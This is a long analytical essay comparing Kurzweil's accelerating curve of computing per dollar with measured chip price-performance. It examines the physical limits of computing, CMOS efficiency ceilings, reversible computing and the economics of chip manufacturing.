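When a commenter asked how a 1,000-fold gain was possible, the poster did not name a technology that would deliver it. The post argues that forecasters should allow for changes they cannot foresee, and that recent studies measure only the flattening part of the GPU's S-curve. The poster was also reluctant to bet against a curve that had held for 123 years, and argued that anyone who used an exponential trend to forecast a decade ahead during the past century would have been consistently wrong.

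### How well the curve fits the past

The table compares growth per decade in Kurzweil's formula with measured growth. The measurements up to 2005 are Nordhaus's, and his last period runs to 2006. The later measurements are Coyle and Hampton's estimates for processors and GPUs, and Epoch AI's figures for two Nvidia chips, the P100 (2016) and the GB300 (2025). The higher figure for those chips is based on counting a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

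| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Measured growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 23 | 91 |
| 1955–1965 | 34 | 70 |
| 1965–1975 | 54 | 38 |
| 1975–1985 | 90 | 9 |
| 1985–1995 | 160 | 1,700 |
| 1995–2005 | 310 | 440 |
| 2005–2015 | 670 | 8 (processors), 27 (GPUs) |
| 2015–2025 | 1,550 | 55 to 250 (AI chips) |

Over the first sixty years, the formula fits the record well. It gives total growth of about 190 billion-fold, within a factor of ten of the 1.6 trillion-fold that Nordhaus's rates give. Someone who looked at the record in 2005 had good reason to take the curve seriously. Since then, growth has been far slower than the curve predicts in every row.

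Even before 2005, growth did not accelerate steadily from decade to decade. It slowed for thirty years, jumped, and slowed again. A forecaster who assumed that each decade would repeat the previous decade's growth would have overestimated it in 1955, 1965, 1975, 1995 and 2005, and underestimated it only in 1985 and 2015. The poster's statement about exponential forecasts is more accurate for forecasters who extended trends from before the war, when growth was much slower.

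How much slower growth was before the 1940s is uncertain, and Kurzweil's curve depends on the answer. His formula gives growth of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, and Moravec's figure is a thousandfold improvement over manual methods. But Nordhaus found that the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His fitted trend shows the cost of computing falling by 0.6% a year before 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. AI Impacts describes growth before the 1940s as small and ambiguous. If there was little progress in that period, the long record looks more like a sudden jump when electronic machines arrived, followed by uneven growth, than like a smooth curve.

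*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* also drew a reply from an AI researcher and former chip designer, who checked the trend against Wikipedia's list of cheap machines. The first hundredfold gain on the list took six years, from 1997 to 2003. The second took nine years, to 2012, and the third took eleven, ending with the RX 7600, which the poster had also added to Kurzweil's chart. These gains equal about 2,200-fold, 170-fold and 66-fold growth per decade. The list is unreliable, as AI Impacts found, but the slowdown is large and agrees with better data.

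The poster could still describe the RX 7600 as on trend because the chart covers such a wide range. Kurzweil's formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023. It gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, more than 100 times what the RX 7600 offered. That gap is only about a tenth of the chart's height, but it is larger than the growth that Epoch AI's current trend would produce over the next decade.

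### Which machines and which operations

A chart of famous or record-breaking machines can also mislead. Nagy and colleagues used only machines that beat all earlier ones, because their data were incomplete and a series of records is at least well defined. Such a series shows the best performance available, which most buyers did not have. Moravec noticed that the spread between machines narrowed in the 1990s, probably because competition drove out the worst ones. Typical machines must then have improved faster than the best ones, so an average over all machines would exaggerate progress at the frontier in that decade. In other periods an average may understate that progress, and choosing record machines does not always favour the accelerating curve.

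Mixing number formats causes a larger error. In the comments on the 2023 post, the poster compared several chips by their supposed 8-bit speeds. A commenter pointed out that the figure for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, was for general-purpose 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The figure for the H100, a server chip, was for 8-bit matrix arithmetic with sparsity, which doubles the peak speed. The table compares the chips again using 8-bit matrix arithmetic without sparsity.

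| Chip | Price | Poster's figure, trillion operations per second per $1,000 | On the same basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $1,600 | 52 | 413 |
| TPU v5e | about $4,730 | 83 | 83 |
| H100 | $30,603 | 129 | 65 |

The H100 falls from first place to last, and the RTX 4090 becomes about six times as good value. Switching formats can also make a chart show growth that didn't happen. The H100 performs 67 trillion general-purpose operations per second, or 3,958 trillion by the highest count. If one point on a chart used the lower figure and the next used the higher, the same chip would seem to have improved 59-fold, which is more than five years of progress at the poster's doubling time.

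Counting the faster operations is defensible, because Kurzweil wrote that he based his figures from 2000 onwards on neural-network calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than a processor's ordinary arithmetic. AI chips, with their short number formats, are therefore the right machines for testing his forecast. But even the RTX 4090, the best value in the table, fell short of his formula by a factor of about 26 in 2023.

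Consumer cards such as the RX 7600 are also hard to compare with the earlier points on such charts, many of which are complete computers. The card needs a computer around it, so switching from computers to cards lowers the price without any technical progress. A cheap card may also be poor value for AI if it has too little memory or slow links to other cards. The poster replied that mid-range hardware has always offered the best value, since the newest chips sell at a premium. That justifies using mid-range machines throughout the chart, but the price should still include the rest of the computer.

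Another commenter attributed the high price of server chips to profit, citing reports that Nvidia's margins on the H100 were 80 to 90%. Selling at cost would make the chips five to ten times cheaper, but this could happen only once, and the reported cost probably left out research and some testing and packaging. AMD had little room to cut the price of the RX 7600, since its operating profit in 2023 was about $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

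### Whether a successor will arrive in time

The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil's forecast depends on the cost of computing continuing to fall at the old rate after transistors stop shrinking, and that Kurzweil gives no reason why other technologies would keep to that rate. Economists avoid predicting a quantity from its own past when the process behind it is changing, as it does when one technology replaces another.

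Kurzweil answers in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the pressure to find a new technology grows as the limits of the old one become apparent. Transistors arrived when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, and by 2001 dozens of projects were working on three-dimensional circuits. This is a good reason to expect more research, but the forecast depends on how soon that research produces something cheaper than a mature industry's product, which may take ten years or forty.

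Kurzweil's timetable has slipped. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional computing to take over during the 2010s. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the technologies in development. AI chips in 2026 are still integrated circuits made of silicon transistors, and IBM's design for stacking transistors may be years from commercial production.

Part of the growth Kurzweil extrapolated also came from rising clock speeds, which stalled in about 2004. He reasoned that each halving of transistor area gave twice as many transistors that ran twice as fast, which quadrupled computing power every two years. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that his 2005 book still showed clock speeds rising until 2016, because he had relied on an industry roadmap.

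Computer memory shows that growth can slow for a long time without a new technology to restore it. According to Rieber and Muehlhauser, makers quadrupled the capacity of a memory chip every three years for two decades, which is about 100-fold per decade. From 1998 they only doubled it every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once. One of the poster's defenders remarked that people who give reasons why computing per dollar cannot improve have always been wrong. That may be true of people who predicted no improvement at all, but the issue here is the rate of improvement.

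The GPU, which the poster would count as a new technology in the series, arrived at about the time ordinary processors slowed down. It kept growth going but did not make it accelerate. GPUs' computing per dollar grew only about 17-fold per decade between 2006 and 2021, much more slowly than ordinary computers' had in the 1990s.

### Chips sold since the forecast

AI chips sold since 2023 provide a test because neither Kurzweil nor the poster could have fitted a trend to them in advance. In Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, computing per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025.

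| Forecast | Expected gain over the same 2¾ years |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold by 2030 | 15-fold |
| Kurzweil's formula | 8.4-fold |
| Tenfold by 2030 | 2.5-fold |
| Measured | 2.5-fold |

The exact match with the slower forecast is partly luck, since most of the gain came from one change of chip generation. The shortfall against the accelerating curve is too large to attribute to luck. Counting the newest chips' 4-bit operations as equal to the H100's 8-bit ones would raise the measured gain to about fivefold at most. A 1,000-fold gain by 2030 would now require another 400-fold gain in less than five years, with computing per dollar doubling about every six months.

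The level of price-performance is even further from the curve. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on an average AI chip bought about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, if all of them were 4-bit. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, about 300 times as many. Allowing for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve the gap, and using Google's cheaper TPU v6e instead of the average chip would narrow it by a further factor of 2.6.

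The poster had expected demand for AI to bring prices down, as manufacturers learned to make chips more cheaply in large numbers. Sales surged, but the H100's value for money improved by only about 25%. Epoch AI's current doubling time of 1.7 years is about twice the formula's. A new technology could still raise the rate, but it would first have to make up for two decades of growth below the curve.

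## Physical limits on computing

Some physical limits apply to every computer, whatever it is made of. Others come from silicon transistors and metal wires, and a new technology could avoid them. The table lists the main limits of both kinds and what each one restricts.

| Limit | Comes from | What it bounds | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | Laws of physics | Energy per erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
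| Margolus-Levitin bound | Laws of physics | Speed for a given energy | 6 × 10³³ operations per second per joule |
| Bekenstein bound | Laws of physics | Information for a given size and energy | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram in one litre |
| Speed of light | Laws of physics | Communication | 30 centimetres per nanosecond |
| Atomic spacing | Solid materials | Density | About one device per nanometre |
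| Leakage | Transistors | Energy per operation, by keeping voltage up | About 0.2 volts |
| Heat removal | Cooling methods | Speed and density together | Varies with the cooling |
| Wire resistance and capacitance | Metal wires | Communication and energy per operation | About 2 picofarads per centimetre |

None of these is a limit on computing per dollar. They affect it indirectly, because energy and silicon cost money.

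### Limits from the laws of physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit releases heat. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same one, so information cannot vanish when a circuit resets a bit to zero. If it goes into another bit of the computer, the circuit has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, their entropy rises by at least *k* ln 2, and they carry that entropy away as heat.

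Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. A 16-bit operation that replaces two numbers with one takes in 32 bits and leaves 16. It therefore erases at least 16 bits and must release at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules as heat. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for such an operation, about 15 million times the minimum.

The Margolus-Levitin bound limits speed. A quantum system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the old one, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

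2*E*/π*ħ*

operations per second, or 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. The computer does not use this energy up, and can use it again for the next operation. Adding processors does not raise the total, because each one then has a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

The Bekenstein bound limits information. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2)

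bits, where *c* is the speed of light.

Lloyd combined limits of this kind to calculate what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do. If all its mass became usable energy (*E* = *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The Bekenstein bound would allow it 1.6 × 10⁴² bits of memory. Lloyd's own estimate is far lower, 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, because he calculated how much information that energy could hold as radiation filling the litre. Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound, and a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

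These figures are a poor guide to machines that anyone could build. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would turn the machine into a plasma at about 600 million kelvins. Lloyd compares the memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors would be just as hard. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the computer would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

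Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, but moving data in and out would be slow. At a trillion bits per second, reading a memory of 10²³ bits would take over 3,000 years.

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that Lloyd's bounds would let Moore's law continue for 150 years, while the chip industry's roadmap projected 10 to 20. Markov concludes that such bounds are too loose to affect practical computers. Even so, a one-kilogram machine that started at the H100's speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and became 16,000 times as fast every decade would reach Lloyd's maximum in only about 85 years.

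### Limits of present chips

Some parts of a transistor are almost as thin as an atom. By the 22-nanometre generation of the early 2010s, the insulating layer under a transistor's gate was about half a nanometre thick. At that thickness, current leaks through the layer, and a few missing atoms can change how the transistor behaves.

Transistors still have room to shrink in other dimensions. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100's transistors are about 100 nanometres apart on average. They put the smallest possible width of a transistor at 2.5 to 15 nanometres. If transistors could be placed that close together, 40 to 1,600 times as many would fit on a chip. In the industry roadmap they cite, the spacing between gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would make chips 1.6 times as dense.

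Stacking can increase a chip's density without making its parts smaller. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's new stacked design has nearly twice the density of the chip IBM showed in 2021 and is up to 70% more energy-efficient. Doubling every five years would be fourfold growth per decade.

Heat makes stacking circuits harder. The H100 gives off 700 watts from a chip of about 8 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Adding a second layer of equally active circuits would double the heat but not the area it can escape through. Since the end of Dennard scaling, denser chips have needed either better cooling or transistors that switch less often.

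Leakage limits how far designers can reduce the voltage. Energy use depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut energy use by a factor of 12. In theory, transistors can switch at 0.036 volts. But at low voltages they switch more slowly, so they leak for longer during each operation. Studies of real circuits found that total energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts. With slower switching, each chip also performs fewer operations per second, so saving energy this way can reduce the computing obtained per dollar of hardware.

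Wires now limit chips more than transistors do. Thinner wires have more resistance, and wires packed closer together have more capacitance, so designers can make wires fast or dense but not both. Wires overtook logic gates as the main source of delay in a chip around 2000, and a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one clock cycle. Markov reports that 50 to 80% of the gates in fast chips are repeaters, which boost signals along the wires and do no calculation.

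Moving data also takes more energy than arithmetic. The table gives the approximate energies that Ho and colleagues collected.

| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, enough energy for more than 500 operations. Smaller transistors do little to reduce this, because the capacitance of a wire depends on its length and hardly at all on its thickness. According to Ho and colleagues, capacitance per centimetre did not improve between 2007 and 2022.

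The speed of light limits how quickly processors can communicate, however good the wiring. In *t* steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach about *t*² processors, and each can do at most *t* steps of work, so together they can do about *t*³ steps. A calculation that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors the chip has. In a three-dimensional block the total is about *t*⁴, and the minimum falls to about 1,000 steps. Markov, who takes this argument from a 1988 paper by David Fisher, considers it one of the few reasonably tight limits on computing. It applies to the time a single calculation takes, so a buyer running many separate calculations can still get more computing per dollar.

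### Limits that engineers got round

Engineers have passed several limits that once looked firm. The best-known example is the diffraction limit on printing circuits with light. Even with the best optics, a lens cannot focus light of wavelength *λ* to a spot much smaller than *λ*/2.8. Chip makers used 193-nanometre light, whose limit of 69 nanometres should have ruled out the 65-nanometre generation. But they kept using the same light down to the 14-nanometre generation by distorting the printing masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and by printing dense patterns in several passes.

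Engineers could not make the gate's insulating layer thinner, so they changed the shape of the transistor. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, which gives it better control of the current and allows a thicker insulator.

FinFETs also solved much of the leakage problem. In the early 2000s, the industry roadmap predicted that leakage would soon account for most of a processor's power. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older, flat transistors, they would waste 520 watts. Ho and colleagues calculate that FinFETs reduce the loss to about a hundredth of a watt.

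Markov also gives examples of forecasts that were too optimistic because they assumed solutions nobody had yet found. One roadmap projected that processors would run at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz.

The limits that engineers got around all depended on a particular method, such as printing a pattern in one pass or building transistors flat. Their success is a reason to doubt any ceiling that assumes present designs. It is weaker evidence for growth as fast as 16,000-fold per decade, because it only helped to keep transistor counts doubling about every two years.

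### Koomey's law

In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per joule, had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, which is 83-fold growth per decade. When he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016, they found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000, which is 14-fold growth per decade.

AI chips have improved faster. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a rate that compounds to 29-fold per decade. Some products have improved even faster for short periods. AMD made its mobile processors about 32 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, equivalent to about 320-fold per decade.

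If price-performance grew much faster than energy efficiency, each dollar of hardware would draw much more power. An H100 costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts, or 23 watts per $1,000. If price-performance grew 16,000-fold over ten years and efficiency grew 29-fold, $1,000 of hardware would draw 550 times as much power, about 13 kilowatts. To keep power per dollar constant, efficiency would have to match price-performance by doubling every 8.6 months, more than twice as often as it did before 2000.

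### The ceiling for CMOS

CMOS is the transistor technology on which nearly all present chips are built. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy that one 4-bit operation needs:

*E* = *QN* + *CLMV*².

The first term is the energy for switching transistors, and the second is the energy for charging wires. The table defines the symbols and gives the range that Ho and colleagues considered possible for a fully optimized chip.

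| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| *N* | Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| *C* | Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| *L* | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| *M* | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| *V* | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest values of *Q* are about ten times the Landauer limit, because a transistor that switched with less energy would make too many errors. The low end of the range for *N* is based on a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation. The upper end allows for control circuits and other overhead. The H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplication itself would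 need.

Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Taking the middle value of every range would give about twice that. The mean is lower because the total energy includes both transistors and wires, so a high value for either is enough to make the efficiency low.

The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling five times higher or lower would not be surprising. The spread comes from the researchers' judgement of what is possible rather than from repeated measurements. The ranges for wires are especially uncertain because they assume that wires will shrink along with transistors and that a chip can do most of its work without fetching data from far away. If either assumption fails, the ceiling is lower.

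To compare this ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it to 16-bit operations. They assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. If energy grew only in proportion to length, as it does for moving data, the possible improvement would be about 830-fold.

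Starting from the H100, a 207-fold improvement in efficiency would take 16 years at Rahman's rate of 40% a year and 20 years at Koomey's slower rate. If efficiency grew 16,000-fold per decade, CMOS would reach the ceiling in five and a half years.

### How long the headroom would last

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses the efficiency ceiling to derive a ceiling on computing per dollar. It estimates that current hardware provides about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. This is the H100's speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, multiplied by the 32 million seconds in a year and divided by its price of about $30,000.

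The ceiling comes from the cost of energy alone:

- At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the present price, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules.
- At about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, that is enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations.
- Spread over a ten-year working life, this gives 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar.

The gap between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ is five orders of magnitude. Growth of 16,000-fold per decade, or 4.2 orders of magnitude, would close it in about 12 years. Closing it would take about 29 years at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips since 2023.

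However, the present value is in 16-bit operations on the H100, while the ceiling is in 4-bit operations. In 16-bit operations, the ceiling falls to about 10²², only four orders of magnitude above the present value. The gap is the same in 4-bit operations, because a dollar spent on the average AI chip at the end of 2025 bought about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ of them per year, compared with a ceiling of 10²³.

GATE allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. The table shows how long different amounts of headroom would last at the claimed rate, at Epoch AI's estimate of the current rate, and at the slower rate Epoch AI found for GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

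| Headroom | 16,000-fold per decade | 49% a year | Doubling every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 7 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 4 orders (same format) | 9.5 years | 23 years | 33 years |
| 5 orders (*GATE*'s central values) | 12 years | 29 years | 41 years |
| 7 orders | 17 years | 40 years | 57 years |

With formats matched, CMOS has room to improve by four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, which is less than the 16,000-fold growth claimed for one decade. The estimate is uncertain enough that one decade may still be possible. Two decades would need 8.4 orders of magnitude, more than the most generous case in the table.

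The true ceiling is probably lower than GATE's central value, because the calculation leaves out the cost of the chip itself and assumes very cheap electricity. According to the model's documentation, other bottlenecks could also stop progress before chips reach the energy limit.

Growth would probably also slow well before reaching the ceiling. In *GATE*, the growth rate of hardware efficiency is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left, so it halves once half of them are gone. If growth started at the claimed rate with five orders of magnitude left, and nothing else changed the rate, price-performance would rise about 700-fold in the first decade instead of 16,000-fold. If growth started at 49% a year, price-performance would rise 29-fold instead of 54-fold.

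### New devices and reversible computing

The CMOS ceiling does not apply to every possible computer. Ho and colleagues left out optical, analogue and spin-based devices, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic.

A new device that still erased bits could in principle use far less energy than CMOS. At the estimated ceiling for CMOS, a 4-bit operation uses 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The Landauer limit for an operation that erases only four bits is about 18,000 times lower. Reaching that limit would provide one more decade of growth at the claimed rate, but a practical device would need a margin against errors, and its circuits would erase more than four bits per operation.

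In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) came close to the limit with a bit stored in the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting niobium film at 4.2 kelvins. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places, and a magnetic sensor tracked its movement. They calculated the energy lost in each cycle from the force on the vortex and the delay in its response. The lowest loss during regular switching was four times the Landauer limit. The current drove the vortex in a steady rhythm instead of resetting it to a chosen state, so this was not a true erasure.

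The limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvins than at room temperature, but refrigeration cancels this advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator that releases its heat at 300 kelvins needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule at 4.2 kelvins. Including that work, the bit uses about four times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators are much less efficient. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that cooling considerably shrinks the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The bit was also slow. Its lowest energy figure came from 300 cycles per second, and it used about ten times as much energy at 100,000. Present chips run at billions of cycles per second.

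Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in steps that can be run backwards. After copying out the answer, it undoes the intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that no fundamental minimum is known for the energy a reversible logic gate must lose.

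Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers its electric charge. Markov points out that conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and repeaters, which erase no information. An ordinary circuit charges a wire suddenly and loses ½*CV*² as heat, where *C* is now the wire's total capacitance. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually. If the charging time *t* is much longer than *RC*, where *R* is the wire's resistance, the circuit loses only about (*RC*/*t*)*CV*² and can return most of the remaining energy to the power supply.

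The idea has been slow to reach practice. A US government advisory group recommended reversible logic in 1984, and about a dozen research programmes have since made adiabatic test chips. The most advanced is Ice River, a chip from the London company Vaire Computing. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, an article in Science News, reports that in an August 2025 test Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself.

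Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. A 1.41-fold gain matches the 30% saving and equals about four months of growth at the claimed rate. The chip handled data at 500 megahertz. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that its logic consisted of simple circuits such as adders because the company had concentrated on the power supply. Vaire intends its second chip to compete with ordinary designs on performance, power and area.

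Peddie reports in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* that in April 2026 Vaire was still working on proof of concept rather than commercial products. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Frank's earlier research at Sandia National Laboratories could improve energy efficiency by up to 4,000-fold, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). That would add 3.6 orders of magnitude to the energy ceiling, but Ice River has achieved only 0.15.

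Even a large gain in energy efficiency might not raise computing per dollar. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on a design tool for reversible circuits, lists the extra hardware these circuits need: additional lines to carry data, outputs that serve only to preserve information, and circuits to undo each calculation. *RENESIS* also finds that the energy adiabatic circuits use per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a chip that runs at a tenth of the speed uses about a tenth of the energy per operation.

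Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how AI could benefit from running chips more slowly to save energy, since much of its work can be divided among many chips. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one at full speed for about a tenth of the energy, but the buyer has to pay for ten chips. This is worthwhile only if energy costs much more than hardware, or if slow, cool chips become far cheaper to make.

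## Economic limits on cheaper computing

A chip that does twice as much but costs twice as much gives its buyer no more computing per dollar. Computing per dollar can therefore stop growing while better chips are still physically possible, if price rises as fast as performance. Buyers also pay for electricity, which sets a minimum cost for computing however cheap the hardware becomes.

### If the chip were free

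The H100 illustrates how far cheaper hardware alone could reduce the cost of computing. It costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts. If it runs continuously at full power for five years, it uses about 30,700 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the present price in *GATE*, the electricity costs $3,070, bringing the total with the chip to $33,070.

If the chip were free, the same computing would cost $3,070, and computing per dollar would rise about elevenfold. In general, the gain from a free chip is

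1 + (price of the chip ÷ cost of its electricity).

The table shows how the result depends on working life and the price of power. *GATE* uses ten years and one cent for its ceiling.

| Working life | Price per kilowatt-hour | Cost of electricity | Gain if the chip were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 cents | $3,070 | 11-fold |
| 10 years | 10 cents | $6,140 | 6-fold |
| 5 years | 5 cents | $1,530 | 21-fold |
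| 5 years | 1 cent | $307 | 99-fold |

The real gain would be smaller, because the buyer would still pay for cooling, networking and a building. At the claimed rate of 16,000-fold per decade, price-performance grows elevenfold in two and a half years. Any further growth would need more operations per joule or cheaper power.

If costs fell 16,000-fold in ten years, work that now costs $33,070 would cost $2.07. Even if chips were free, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, operations per joule would have to rise about 1,500-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated that CMOS chips could improve on the H100 by at most 207-fold. With electricity at one cent, the required improvement would be about 150-fold, which is within that limit, but the chips would still have to be free.

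The claim concerns only money spent on hardware, so electricity costs don't strictly contradict it, but they would soon exceed the price of the hardware. After a decade at the claimed rate, $1,000 of hardware would use about $11,000 of electricity a year if energy efficiency kept improving as fast as it has recently.

At measured rates of improvement, electricity only slightly limits the fall in computing costs. If hardware became 54 times cheaper over a decade and energy efficiency rose 29-fold, the total cost of doing the H100's work would fall 50-fold, and electricity's share of it would grow from 9% to 16%. The share may already be higher for newer chips. Nvidia's GB300 is rated at 1,400 watts, twice the H100's power, so electricity makes up a larger share of its cost than of the H100's unless it sells for more than $60,000.

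That rating comes from OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), which compares Nvidia's chips with Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running trained models. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which cuts the electricity needed for a task by a third to nearly a half. But when electricity is 9% of the cost, the task becomes only 3 to 4% cheaper, unless the chip is also cheaper to buy.

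### Factories and their machines

Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises 5.7-fold per decade. Transistors can still get cheaper. If a factory processes the same amount of silicon and the number of transistors per unit area doubles every two years, its output of transistors rises 32-fold in a decade, so the factory's cost per transistor falls 5.7-fold. If factory costs stayed constant, it would fall 32-fold.

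Factory costs have risen more slowly than this in recent years. A new plant cost about $14 billion in 2015. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* reports a price of $48.5 billion for a plant owned by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The plant should begin mass production of 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028. Its price is about 3.5 times that of the 2015 plant, which means that costs doubled every six or seven years.

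Even that may overstate the increase, because TSMC builds its plants in phases and the $48.5 billion figure probably covers several of them. TSMC now builds or converts nine phases a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Significantly Higher Capex Over Next 3 Years* (2026) puts TSMC's total capital spending at $40.9 billion in 2025 and a planned $52 to $56 billion in 2026, which could not pay for nine phases a year at $48.5 billion each.

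The machines that print circuits have also become more expensive. The Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* puts early models at €100 to €120 million, later ones at €140 to €170 million, and the new "High-NA" models, which print finer detail, at more than €350 million. ASML bases its prices partly on how much a machine is worth to the customer, so when a new machine lets a chip maker produce more, ASML can keep part of the saving by charging more for the machine.

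A higher price matters less if the machine prints more chips. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that Samsung, TSMC and Intel have agreed on a technical change that could raise the output of High-NA machines by 40%. That increase would cut the machine cost per chip by 29%.

Few companies can afford to compete at this level. TSMC has spent about 30% of its revenue on plants and equipment over the past three years, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A company investing the same share would need $160 billion in annual revenue to pay for a $48.5 billion project in one year. TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $160 billion a year. It makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, and its only rivals in the most advanced manufacturing are Samsung and Intel.

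### Whether transistors are still getting cheaper

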